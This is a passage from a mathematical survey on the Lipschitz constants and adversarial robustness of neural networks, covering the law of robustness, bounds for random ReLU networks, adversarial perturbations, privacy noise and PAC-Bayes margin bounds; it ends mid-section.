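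N = Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀTxᵢ = ⟨T, Ω⟩, with Ω = y₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + y_N x_N x_Nᵀ,

where ⟨T, Ω⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This is at most ‖Ω‖ times the sum of the singular values of T, which is at most k‖T‖. In a direction v fixed in advance, vᵀΩv is a sum of N terms of size about 1/d with random signs, so it is of order √N/d. A net argument shows that the spectral norm of Ω, its value in the worst direction, is larger by a factor of about √d. For N at least d, it is at most a constant times √(N/d). Therefore

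‖T‖ ≥ c√(Nd)/k,

for some constant c > 0. On the unit ball, the network's Lipschitz constant is 2‖T‖, so the bound is at least as strong as the conjecture, since k need not exceed d here.

Bubeck and colleagues also proved the conjecture for every Lipschitz activation when N is about d. Their proof pairs each sample labelled +1 with one labelled −1. The network's output must change by 2 between the two samples, and it depends only on k linear combinations of the inputs. The spectral norm of a random covariance matrix limits how far apart the paired samples can be, on average, when the distance is measured using only those k combinations.

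For larger N, they proved a weaker result. If the network has no bias terms and its activation has Lipschitz constant 1, then for some data sets ‖a‖ · ‖W‖ is at least √(N/k), where W is the matrix with rows w₁, …, w_k. This product is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it can be large even if the network is smooth.

Their experiments agreed with the conjecture. They trained networks to memorise random labels and recorded the largest gradient across 1000 random inputs. With N = 10,000 samples and N neurons, it stayed roughly constant as d increased, while with 10N/d neurons it grew in proportion to √d. Random inputs can miss the steepest point, so these measurements are lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant.

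### The general law

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general version without using the norm of a random matrix. Let a model have p parameters of moderate size, and suppose it fits N noisy labels better than the noise level by a fixed margin. Up to logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

√(Nd/p).

For a linear model, p = d and this is √N, as derived above. For a two-layer network, p is about kd, which gives √(N/k).

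The proof starts with a single function f, fixed before the data are drawn, with Lipschitz constant L. By Gaussian concentration, f(x) rarely strays from its average by more than a few times L/√d. At least one of the labels +1 and −1 differs from that average by 1 or more, and the chance that f takes that value at a random input is at most about e^(−cd/L²) for some constant c. About half of the N samples have that label, so the chance that f fits all of them is at most about e^(−cNd/L²), with a smaller constant c.

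The rest of the proof uses a net of functions instead of directions. A finite list of functions can approximate every function that the model can represent with p bounded parameters, and the logarithm of the list's length is p up to logarithmic factors. The union bound over this list succeeds unless p is at least of order Nd/L², and rearranging this condition gives the law.

A construction shows that the trade-off is close to the best possible. Placing a smooth bump on each sample takes N(d + 1) parameters and gives a bounded Lipschitz constant. Projecting the inputs to p/N dimensions before placing the bumps uses about p parameters and gives a constant of order √(Nd/p).

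Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires between 10⁶ and 10⁷ parameters. In the experiments, accuracy on perturbed images rose sharply at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and kept improving up to about 3 × 10⁶. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The effective dimension is a guess, and the experiments measured accuracy on new images, whereas the law concerns the fit to the training data.

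The law has several conditions:

- The labels must contain noise, and the model must fit part of it. Stopping training at the noise level avoids the conclusion.
- The parameters must not be too large. With three layers and unlimited weights, Bubeck and Sellke found networks that violate the law.
- The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that every Lipschitz function of them concentrates as it does for Gaussian inputs, or come from a mixture of such distributions.

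*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the original conjecture for two-layer networks without limiting the weights, up to one logarithmic factor, for every continuous piecewise-linear activation. Each neuron with such an activation bends the function along one or more hyperplanes. Bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel, and a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot change slope by more than 2L at a bend. A small Lipschitz constant therefore limits the size of every bend, however large the weights are, and this restores a finite net. The argument does not carry over to smooth activations, for which the conjecture remains open in general.

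The condition on the inputs matters more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removed it, but for arbitrary inputs in a bounded region the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant drops to about √(N/p), losing the factor of √d. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) studied an intermediate case, inputs with exponential tails. The original rate still holds if p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61N. Beyond that, the lower bound falls to about N√d/p, and Peter gave an example in which the original rate does fail. Under this weaker bound, a bounded Lipschitz constant requires only about N√d parameters instead of Nd.

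Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites an analysis by Bombari and colleagues of random-features models, in which only the last layer is trained. By their measure, these models stay sensitive to perturbations no matter how many parameters they have.

### Noise added for privacy

An organisation that holds personal records can publish XᵀX with random noise added, so that the result reveals little about any one person. Cynthia Dwork and co-authors analysed this method in 2014. If E is the noise, a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose off-diagonal entries have standard deviation σ, the published value in direction v is wrong by vᵀEv. For a direction fixed in advance, this error has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ. In the worst direction it is about

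‖E‖ ≈ 2σ√d,

or 20σ for d = 100. An analyst who computes the direction of greatest variance from the published matrix needs this larger limit, because the noise influenced the choice. For a list of a million directions written down before the noise is drawn, the union bound gives a limit of about 7.6σ.

The required σ depends on how much one person can change the matrix. If every record has length at most 1, adding or removing a person changes XᵀX by at most 1 in Frobenius norm. Differential privacy requires that such a change alter the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from an extra probability δ. For ε below 1, the standard choice is σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is 10.6, and the worst error for d = 100 is about 212.

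With a million records of length about 1, spread evenly over the 100 directions, XᵀX is about 10,000 in every direction. The privacy noise adds a worst-case error of 2.1 per cent, about the same as the 2.0 per cent from sampling. With 10,000 records, XᵀX is about 100 in each direction, so the worst-case noise is larger than the signal, and the sampling error is 21 per cent. The relative error shrinks like 1/N for privacy noise and like 1/√N for sampling.

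Low effective rank reduces the sampling error but not the privacy noise, which has the same size in all d directions. In the earlier example with 10,000 measurements and an effective rank of 9.8, suppose there are a million records, each rescaled to length about 1. The worst sampling error is then about 0.6 per cent of the largest variance, and the worst error from the privacy noise is 2.1 per cent.

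## Neural networks with random weights

Before training, a neural network is a chain of Gaussian matrices with a simple nonlinear step after each one. It has not fitted any data, so the law of robustness does not apply, and its sensitivity depends only on its shape and the random draw. The product of the matrices' spectral norms is an upper bound on that sensitivity, but it can be hundreds of times too high.

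### The network and its initial weights

The standard theoretical example has d inputs, L hidden layers of N units each, and one output. (In this section N is a width, not a number of samples.) Each unit takes a weighted sum t of the values in the previous layer and outputs max(t, 0), a function called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. With h₀ = x, the network computes

h_k = ReLU(W_k h_{k−1}) for k = 1, …, L, and then Φ(x) = a·h_L.

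Here W₁ is an N × d matrix, W₂, …, W_L are N × N matrices, and a is a list of N output weights. Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum. The biases are zero until the discussion of biases below.

The entries of the matrices W_k are independent normal variables with standard deviation √(2/N), and the output weights have standard deviation 1. This is a variant of a scheme that Kaiming He and co-authors introduced. For a fixed vector h, the N entries of W_k h have variance 2‖h‖²/N. ReLU sets about half of them to zero, which halves their mean square, so the squared length of the result averages N · ½ · 2‖h‖²/N = ‖h‖². A fixed input therefore keeps its squared length, on average, through all the layers. For an input of length 1, the output Φ(x) is close to a standard normal variable.

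### The product of the norms

ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the Lipschitz constant of each hidden layer is at most ‖W_k‖. When one function follows another, their Lipschitz constants multiply at most, and hence

Lip(Φ) ≤ ‖a‖ · ‖W_L‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖.

The Gaussian bounds give a norm of about √(2/N)(√N + √d) for the first matrix, 2√2 ≈ 2.83 for each square matrix, and √N for the output weights. For d = 100, N = 160,000 and L = 3, the product of these norms is about 4,600.

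At any one input, the real slope of the network is far smaller. Near a given x, each hidden unit is either on, passing its sum forward, or off, giving zero. Let D_k be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer k that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The network is linear near x, with gradient

∇Φ(x) = a D_L W_L ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where a is a row. If x is fixed before the weights are drawn, the on and off states behave like fair coin tosses independent of the weights. This follows from symmetry, because reversing the sign of every weight into a unit switches it between on and off without changing the distribution of the weights.

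Half of the rows of each W_k therefore drop out. For any input perturbation, the change in h₁ also stays within a fixed d-dimensional subspace, which is a small part of W₂'s input space. W₂ is independent of this subspace, so it acts there as an N/2 × d Gaussian matrix, with norm about √(2/N)(√(N/2) + √d) = 1 + √(2d/N). The same holds for the other layers.

| Factor | Spectral norm | Largest stretch of the signals that reach it, at a fixed input |
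|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 1.45 | 1.04 |
| W₂ | 2.83 | 1.04 |
| W₃ | 2.83 | 1.04 |
| Output weights | 400 | 10 |
| Product | 4,640 | 11 |

The worst direction of W₂ lies in a 160,000-dimensional space, so it has almost no component in a 100-dimensional subspace drawn independently of it. The effect is larger still for the output weights, which have length 400 but a component of length only about 10 in such a subspace.

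At a typical input, the gradient has a length of about √d, which is 10 here, because its d entries are independent normal variables with variance close to 1, given the on and off states and the weights of every layer after the first. The product of the norms is therefore about 460 times the gradient's length. The output weights contribute a factor of 40, and the hidden layers contribute the rest.

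This calculation fixes x before drawing the weights. The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm over all inputs, and an adversary can search for a steep input, and so choose the matrices D_k, after seeing the weights. A bound on the constant must therefore hold for every on/off combination that some input can produce.

### Counting activation patterns

The list of all on and off states is the activation pattern. With 480,000 hidden units there are 2^480,000 conceivable patterns, but the inputs can produce only a tiny fraction of them. Each unit of the first layer switches along a hyperplane in the input space, and N hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into at most about (eN/d)^d regions. Within one region the sums in the second layer are linear in x, so the second layer divides each region by N more hyperplanes. Repeating this for L layers gives at most

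(eN/(d + 1))^(L(d+1))

patterns, or about 10^1101 in the example.

The logarithm of this number is about 2,535. If the hidden layers together never stretched a signal by more than a factor of about 1, a union bound over the patterns would add about √(2 · 2,535) ≈ 71 to the gradient's typical length of 10. This condition is hard to establish because it must hold for every pattern at once.

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, used the pattern count to prove that, with high probability,

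Lip(Φ) ≤ C (3√2)^L √(ln(eN/(d + 1))) √d

for a universal constant C, provided that N > d + 2. The factor 3√2 is what a cautious limit on the norm of a single square layer would be, so the hidden layers still enter as though their worst directions lined up. Without C, the formula gives about 2,200 in the example, only half of the plain product. Its advantage is in the width. Making the network 100 times wider multiplies the product bound by 10 and this bound by 1.2.

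The same work contains a lower bound of √d/4, valid when N is at least a constant times dL². For a network with one hidden layer, Geuchen and colleagues found upper and lower bounds that are both constant multiples of √d, for any distribution of the biases and almost any width. With more layers, the gap between the bounds grows exponentially with depth. Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright had proved an upper bound of √(d ln N) for networks without biases in 2021, but their proof requires a width of at least order d⁴L, which is 300 million in the example.

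### Inputs that share most of their pattern

Nearby inputs have nearly the same activation pattern, and the pattern count ignores this. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, a paper they revised in October 2026, used it to find the exact order of the Lipschitz constant. For wide networks without biases,

c√(d ln(eL)) ≤ Lip(Φ) ≤ C√(d ln(eL))

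with probability at least 1 − exp(−cd ln(eL)), where c and C are universal constants. For d = 100 and L = 3, √(d ln(eL)) is 14.5. Depth has very little effect, since going from one hidden layer to a hundred multiplies the formula by 2.4, whereas the product of the norms grows by a factor of about 10⁴⁴.

The upper bound starts with the first layer. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two unit vectors with probability equal to the angle between them divided by π. If the vectors are 0.01 apart, about 0.3 per cent of the units, or 500 out of 160,000, are on for one and off for the other. Results on random hyperplane tessellations, which are partitions of a space by random hyperplanes, extend this to all pairs at once. With high probability, for every two unit vectors closer than ε/2, at most a fraction δ of the units are on for one and off for the other, where ε is smaller than δ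 by only a logarithmic factor.

The next step converts a small disagreement in patterns into a small difference in gradients. For two inputs x and y, the difference between the products D_L W_L ⋯ D₁W₁ is a sum of L terms, one for each layer. The term for layer j is the product of three parts:

- the later layers, with the pattern of x
- the units of layer j on which x and y disagree
- the earlier layers, with the pattern of y

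The middle part keeps at most δN rows of a Gaussian matrix. The weights influence which rows these are, so the bound must cover every choice of δN rows. Such a selection still has a norm of only about √δ, up to logarithmic factors. The L terms then sum to at most about L√δ, so keeping the total below γ requires δ of order γ²/L², again up to logarithmic factors.

A net on the input sphere with a spacing of about γ²/L² therefore approximates every gradient to within γ. The logarithm of its size is of order d ln(L/γ) and does not depend on the width. Setting γ to a constant shows that the hidden layers together stretch any signal by at most a universal constant, for any input and any number of layers. A layer-by-layer bound allows a factor of 2.83 per layer.

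Chaining completes the proof. Given the hidden layers, the gradient's response in any fixed direction is a normal variable because the output weights are normal. Dudley's inequality bounds the maximum of these variables by a sum over scales γ = 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Each term is γ times the square root of the logarithm of the size of a net with spacing γ. The coarse scales contribute √(d ln(eL)). At scales below 1/√(L ln(N/d)), Dirksen and colleagues use the pattern count instead, which does not grow as γ shrinks, and these scales add only a constant times √d.

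### Why depth helps the adversary a little

The gradient at one fixed input gives a lower bound of order √d. To show that the factor √(ln(eL)) also belongs in the lower bound, Dirksen and colleagues study how fast the gradient changes with the input. They fix a direction ν and measure the average slope of the network along ν over a segment of length about 1/L centred on an input x. If two inputs on the sphere are at least about 1/L apart, the difference between their slopes is normally distributed with standard deviation of order 1.

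The logarithm of the number of such inputs that fit on the sphere is of order d ln(eL). Sudakov's minoration inequality, a converse to the union bound, implies that the largest of K normal variables is at least of order √(ln K) if the difference between any two has a standard deviation of at least a constant. Here the lower bound is of order √(d ln(eL)). An adversary thus has a larger number of nearly independent attempts against a deeper network, because the network's slope changes over shorter distances.

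An earlier version of the paper left open whether the logarithm was necessary. Dirksen and colleagues gave that version to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and asked whether the gap could be closed. The model suggested using slopes over short segments and drafted a proof, which they checked and rewrote.

The upper bound requires a width of at least CdL⁴ ln²(eL), and the lower bound requires at least CdL⁶ ln(eL), where the constants C are unspecified. For d = 100 and L = 3, these widths are about 36,000C and 153,000C, which is why the example uses such a wide network. For L = 10, the lower bound requires a width of about 330 million C. At the widths and depths used in practice, the theorem does not apply as stated, but it shows which quantities matter.

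### Other perturbation limits, and biases

If the adversary's perturbation is limited in p-norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient. When the limit is on each coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. When the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest of those absolute values. The table gives orders of magnitude, without constants.

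| Limit on the perturbation | Steepest response at a fixed input | Steepest response over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (p = 1) | √(ln d) | √(d ln(eL)) |
| Euclidean length (p = 2) | √d | √(d ln(eL)) |
| Largest change in a coordinate (p = ∞) | d | d√(ln(eL)) |

For p ≥ 2 in general, the order over all inputs is d^(1−1/p) √(ln(eL)), and for p below 2 it stays at √(d ln(eL)).

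When every coordinate may change by ε, choosing the input as well as the perturbation gains only a factor of √(ln(eL)), but in the first row it gains much more. At a fixed input with d = 100, the largest of the 100 partial derivatives is about 2.7. Somewhere on the sphere, the derivative with respect to the first coordinate is of order √d, which is comparable to the length of the whole gradient at other inputs.

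In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative with respect to the first coordinate is the sum, over the active units, of each unit's output weight times its first input weight. Moving the input x through the other d − 1 dimensions changes which units are active but not these products. The number of nearly independent sums this produces is exponential in d, so the largest is of order √d.

Adding biases to a network cannot reduce its Lipschitz constant, whatever the distribution of the biases. Far from the origin, the biases are negligible compared with the weighted sums, so Φ(rx)/r approaches the output of the same network without biases as r grows.

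The upper bound is weaker for networks with biases. Without biases, the gradient does not change when x is rescaled, so a net on the unit sphere is enough. With biases, the net must cover a ball whose radius grows like 3^L, which adds a term of order dL to the logarithm of the net's size. For biases drawn from one fixed symmetric distribution with a bounded density and tails no heavier than exponential, Dirksen and colleagues obtain an upper bound of order √d(√L + √(ln N)). In the example this is 52 instead of 14.5, ignoring constants. Whether the Lipschitz constant can be that large with biases is still open.

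The bounds also depend on the activation function. For smooth activations, Evangelidis and Krahmer (2026) proved an upper bound that does not depend on width but grows exponentially with depth. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) found that measured Lipschitz bounds in small ReLU networks follow different trends with depth before and after training.

### Small perturbations that flip the output

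Suppose the sign of Φ(x) is a yes-or-no answer. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to x that reverses the sign. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of Φ over all inputs, but an adversary usually has to start from a given x.

A linear function f(x) = w·x with Gaussian weights is the case of a single Gaussian row. Its output has magnitude about ‖x‖, and its gradient w has length about √d. Moving x a distance |f(x)|/‖w‖ in the direction −sign(f(x))w brings the output to zero, so the required perturbation is about 1/√d of the length of x. For d = 1000 this is about 3 per cent.

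For a network, the same argument works if the gradient stays nearly constant over the distance that the adversary needs to move. Replacing f by its linear approximation at x causes an error of

|f(x + u) − f(x) − u·∇f(x)| ≤ ‖u‖ · max ‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖ over ‖v‖ ≤ ‖u‖.

The proof therefore needs to show that, for random weights, the gradient at x is large compared with |f(x)|/‖x‖ and changes little nearby. If it changes by at most a tenth of its length, for instance, a step of length 1.2|f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ along the gradient, in the direction that moves f toward zero, changes f by at least 1.08|f(x)| and reverses its sign.

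*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first proof of such a result for Euclidean perturbations. Shamir, Safran and co-authors had already proved that changing a few coordinates is enough, but without bounding how far each must move. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) then relaxed the conditions on the widths. In every case the number of layers is fixed while the dimensions grow, and x is fixed before the weights are drawn.

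| Result | Widths | Activation | Perturbation relative to ‖x‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | ReLU | 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | C√(ln(1/δ)/d), with failure probability δ |
| Montanari and Wu | Any widths that tend to infinity | Almost any that is not constant | 1/√d times a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly |

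The proof is short when each layer is much narrower than the one before. The input x has norm √d, and each weight has variance 1 divided by the number of units in the previous layer, so the output is of order 1. A random matrix with many more columns than rows keeps its smallest singular value away from zero even after most of its columns are deleted. The perturbation affects which units are off, so Daniely and Schacham prove this simultaneously for every set of remaining columns above a given fraction. If enough units stay on, the gradient's norm therefore shrinks by at most a constant factor at each layer.

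The spectral norm ensures that enough units stay on. Each layer's weight matrix has spectral norm of order 1, so moving x by a distance of order √(ln d) changes the sums in each layer by a vector whose length is of the same order. Switching off a unit whose sum was at least a constant requires a constant amount of that vector's squared length, so only about ln d of these units can switch off. The gradient's length therefore stays above some constant throughout the ball. Gradient flow, which follows the gradient continuously, changes the output by at least a constant times the distance travelled. The output at x is at most about √(ln d) in size, so the sign changes within the ball.

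Bartlett and colleagues allow layers of equal or growing width, and show that the gradient barely changes, in direction as well as in length. They write the difference between two gradients as a sum with one term for each layer, a decomposition that Dirksen and colleagues later reused. Each term is small if, uniformly over the ball, few units switch and the other layers have bounded norms. Proving this with a single net over the ball requires each layer's failure probability to be small enough to offset the number of points in the net, which is hard when some layers are narrow. They therefore place a new net at each bottleneck, a layer narrower than all those before it. The image of the ball there has no more dimensions than the bottleneck has units, and the layers up to the next bottleneck are at least as wide, so their failure probabilities are small enough for the union bound.

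The condition on the widths is mild asymptotically but requires enormous layers. For ℓ hidden layers, the proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ ln d_max)^(240ℓ) ln(1/δ) units, where d_max is the largest width. Even with C = 1 and one hidden layer, a d_max of 1000 makes the first factor more than 10²⁰¹, so the theorem describes a limit rather than any network that could be built. The linear picture may hold at much smaller widths. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri, Gidel and Tachet des Combes had already observed the effect in experiments on deeper ReLU networks and proved it for two layers.

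Those earlier proofs also required the width to be less than exponential in a power of d, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be more robust. Montanari and Wu showed that they are not. They follow the network only along the gradient, instead of proving that it is nearly linear in a whole ball. The gradient depends on the weights, so the fixed-direction calculation does not apply directly. But the on/off states in the first layer depend on W₁ only through W₁x, so the part of W₁ that acts on vectors perpendicular to x is independent of these states and can be redrawn without changing them. Conditioning in this way gives the joint distribution of the outputs before and after a step along the gradient.

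For one hidden layer of ReLU units, with ‖x‖ = √d and the same scaling as above, the output f(x) is approximately normal with variance 1/2, and its gradient has length about 0.71. Subtracting s times the gradient from x when the output is positive, or adding it when the output is negative, moves the output by about s/2 towards the opposite sign. With s = 4, the sign changes unless |f(x)| exceeds 2, which happens on only 0.5 per cent of draws. This step has length 2.8, which is 9 per cent of ‖x‖ for d = 1000 and 0.7 per cent for d = 150,000, about the number of values in a small colour photograph.

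### Very deep networks

These theorems fail if depth grows with the dimension. Bartlett and colleagues show that a ReLU network whose depth is polynomial in d can be nearly constant, with probability bounded away from zero. Its output then has the same sign for every input, so no perturbation changes the sign.

This is consistent with a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d at every depth, because the slope in a deep network changes over distances of about 1/L. The network is steep everywhere, but with inputs of length 1, a straight step along the gradient gains only about √d/L before the gradient turns. Since the output is of order 1, this rough estimate suggests that a single step stops working once L is well above √d.

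Montanari and Wu point out that a nearly constant network is a special case because it gives one answer more often than the other. Isoperimetry implies that, for any classifier, if inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and both answers are reasonably common, nearly every input lies within a relative distance of order 1/√d of an input with the other answer. Adversarial perturbations must therefore exist for deep networks adjusted to give both answers, but a single gradient step may not find them.

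### How small a perturbation can be

No perturbation of x shorter than |Φ(x)|/Lip(Φ) can reverse the sign of Φ(x), so an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the length of perturbation needed. For the network with d = 100 and three hidden layers, an input of length 1 typically has an output of absolute value about 0.8. Using the product of the norms as the Lipschitz bound gives a lower bound of only 0.00017. With a Lipschitz constant of 14.5, the lower bound would be 0.055, while a step of about 0.08 along the gradient is enough to reverse the sign. The sharper Lipschitz bound thus gives a lower bound within a constant factor of the length of a successful gradient step, although the constant C in the Lipschitz bound is unknown.

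*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) had proved a lower bound of this kind, with explicit numbers, for networks of infinite width. The result covers convolutional layers, skipped connections and pooling as well as fully connected layers. As the widths go to infinity, the output becomes a Gaussian process, so its values at any finite list of inputs are jointly normal. The bound then follows because the standard deviation of the output at x is at least proportional to ‖x‖, and the difference between the outputs at two inputs is normal, with standard deviation at most proportional to the distance between them.

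The Gaussian width of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is about r√d, so the output can change by about r√d within the ball. Changing an output of size ‖x‖ to zero therefore requires r of order ‖x‖/√d. De Palma and colleagues prove this up to logarithmic factors for every p-norm, when the perturbation and input are measured in the same norm and the input's entries are all of similar size. Together with the attacks above, this result determines the order of the smallest adversarial perturbation up to logarithmic factors.

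The bound's explicit constant is loose. For a fully connected network with d = 1000 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula rules out adversarial perturbations only up to 0.0015 per cent of the input, whereas the exact value for a random linear function is 0.2 per cent. De Palma and colleagues attribute the gap to Dudley's inequality and to the estimate of the net's size, neither of which has sharp constants. In their simulations, the predicted scaling with dimension held from about d = 100.

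The second half of the theorem concerns a direction v chosen without knowledge of the weights. With probability at least 0.95, the network gives the same answer at every point from x to x + tv as it does at x, provided t is at most 3 per cent of ‖x‖, for any d. For a random linear function the exact figure is 16 per cent. When d = 1000, this is 80 times the distance that is safe against an adversary who knows the weights. Random noise can therefore leave a random network's answer unchanged at sizes where an adversary could easily reverse it.

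## Trained networks: what the Gaussian bound still covers and how to measure the rest

Training adjusts a network's weights to its data, so the trained weight matrices are no longer Gaussian and √m + √n no longer predicts their norms. The formula still applies to Gaussian noise added to the weights after training, because the noise is independent of them. The norms of the trained weights have to be measured.

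### Gaussian noise on trained weights

An experiment in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) added independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.004 to every weight in the fully connected layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with 14 billion parameters. These layers hold about 10 billion weights, in matrices of size 13,824 × 5,120 or the transpose. The noise in one matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 34, but its spectral norm is only about

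0.004 (√13,824 + √5,120) ≈ 0.76.

A deliberate change with the same Frobenius norm as the noise could be concentrated in one direction and reach a spectral norm of 34, which is 44 times the noise's. The noisy model scored 0.740 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. An edit of similar total length, designed to make the model forget certain facts, lowered the score to 0.668. The noise barely changed accuracy on those facts, from 0.583 to 0.562.

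To bound the effect on a whole network, let W₁, …, W_L be its weight matrices, with a ReLU step after each one except the last, and let U₁, …, U_L be the noise. Take an input of length at most B, and let Δᵢ be the distance between the noisy and the clean signal after i matrices. The next layer stretches the existing difference by at most ‖Wᵢ₊₁‖ + ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖. It also adds a new error, because the noise Uᵢ₊₁ acts on the clean signal, whose length is at most B‖W₁‖⋯‖Wᵢ‖. Hence

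Δᵢ₊₁ ≤ (‖Wᵢ₊₁‖ + ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖) Δᵢ + ‖Uᵢ₊₁‖ · B‖W₁‖⋯‖Wᵢ‖.

Starting from Δ₀ = 0, the solution is

Δ_L ≤ B [(‖W₁‖ + ‖U₁‖)⋯(‖W_L‖ + ‖U_L‖) − ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖].

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, put this in a simpler form. If ‖Uᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖/L for every layer, the growth factors 1 + 1/L multiply to at most e, and

Δ_L ≤ eB ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖ (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_L‖/‖W_L‖).

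Suppose a network has three 1000 × 1000 matrices of spectral norm 2, and the noise has standard deviation 0.001. With probability at least 0.999, all three noise matrices have spectral norm at most 0.067. The simpler form then bounds the output error by 2.19B, and the exact solution bounds it by 0.83B, while the output can have norm up to 8B. Both bounds hold for every input at once, but they can be far too high, for the same reason that the product of the norms can be.

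### From noise to a generalisation bound

A generalisation bound limits a model's error on new data in terms of its performance on the training data. Neyshabur and colleagues derive one from the PAC-Bayes framework, which gives tighter bounds for models that still perform well when noise is added to their weights. Intuitively, the weights of such a model need to be specified only roughly, so they can contain only limited information from the training sample.

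Consider a classifier that gives each class a score. Its margin on a sample is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Let P be a distribution over weights that does not depend on the data. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, a random perturbation u of the weights w changes every output score by less than γ/4 for all inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over m training samples, the error rate on new data is at most

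(share of training samples with margin at most γ) + 4√((KL + ln(6m/δ))/(m − 1)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of w + u is from P. If P and u are both Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, KL equals ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A larger σ therefore gives a tighter bound, as long as the noise changes the outputs by less than γ/4.

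The proof has three steps:

1. Rescale the layers so that all have the same spectral norm β. This leaves the network's function unchanged, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.
2. Bound the norms of the noise matrices, insert them in the perturbation lemma, and choose the largest σ that keeps the output change below γ/4.
3. Substitute this σ into KL.

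One complication is that σ depends on β, which depends on the data, whereas P may not. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore work out the bound for a grid of values of β and take a union bound over the grid. For layers of width at most h, the second term of the final bound is of order

√(B²L²h ln(Lh) · ‖W₁‖²⋯‖W_L‖² · R / (γ²m)),

apart from a small term in δ. Here R is the sum over the layers of ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖². Each of these ratios lies between 1 and h, and it is small when a few directions dominate the matrix.

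### What the sharp norm saves

For the second step, Neyshabur and colleagues use the tail bound that goes with the matrix Khinchin inequality. It shows that all L noise matrices have norms of at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)) with probability at least 1/2. The Davidson–Szarek bound gives

σ(2√h + √(2 ln(2L)))

with the same probability. For L = 3 and h = 1000, the two limits are 137σ and 65σ. The smaller one allows 2.1 times as much noise, which divides KL by 4.4 and removes the factor ln(Lh) from the theorem, leaving a much smaller term in ln L.

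Dropping the logarithm has no drawback, but the bound remains far from useful. Suppose a network has 3 million weights, and take the favourable case where B‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖ equals γ and each ratio ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖² is 100. The second term then drops below 1 only with more than 350 billion samples in the logarithmic version, and with about 80 billion in the sharp version. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) and *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) both still use the logarithmic version, taking σ√(2h ln(4nh)) as the norm of the noise, where n is the number of layers.

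Changing how the bound depends on the weights can tighten it more. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) uses a covering argument instead of noise. In the revised version of its bound, the sum of the row lengths of Wᵢ replaces √h‖Wᵢ‖_F. This sum is never larger, and the two are equal when all rows have the same length. In the paper's experiments with the image classifier AlexNet, on real and on random labels, the bound rose and fell with the gap between training and test error. Bounds of this kind can therefore rank networks even when their values are too large to be informative.

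Counting parameters gives a term of order √(L²h²/m), up to logarithms. According to Neyshabur and colleagues, their norm-based bound improves on this only if ‖Wᵢ‖_F² is well below (h/L)‖Wᵢ‖². A Gaussian matrix has ‖W‖_F² ≈ (h/4)‖W‖², so the bound is no better than parameter counting for random weights, and any improvement has to come from structure that training creates.

Later work applied the same method to other settings. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) lists extensions of the perturbation lemma to graph neural networks and to adversarial inputs. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) proved bounds for networks under gradient-based attacks. These bounds give a reason to limit the spectral norm of each layer during training, which raised AlexNet's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 under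 three kinds of attack by 9, 11 and 4 percentage points.

### A Gaussian matrix with one planted direction

A simple model of a trained matrix is noise plus one learned pattern,

W = G + θuvᵀ.

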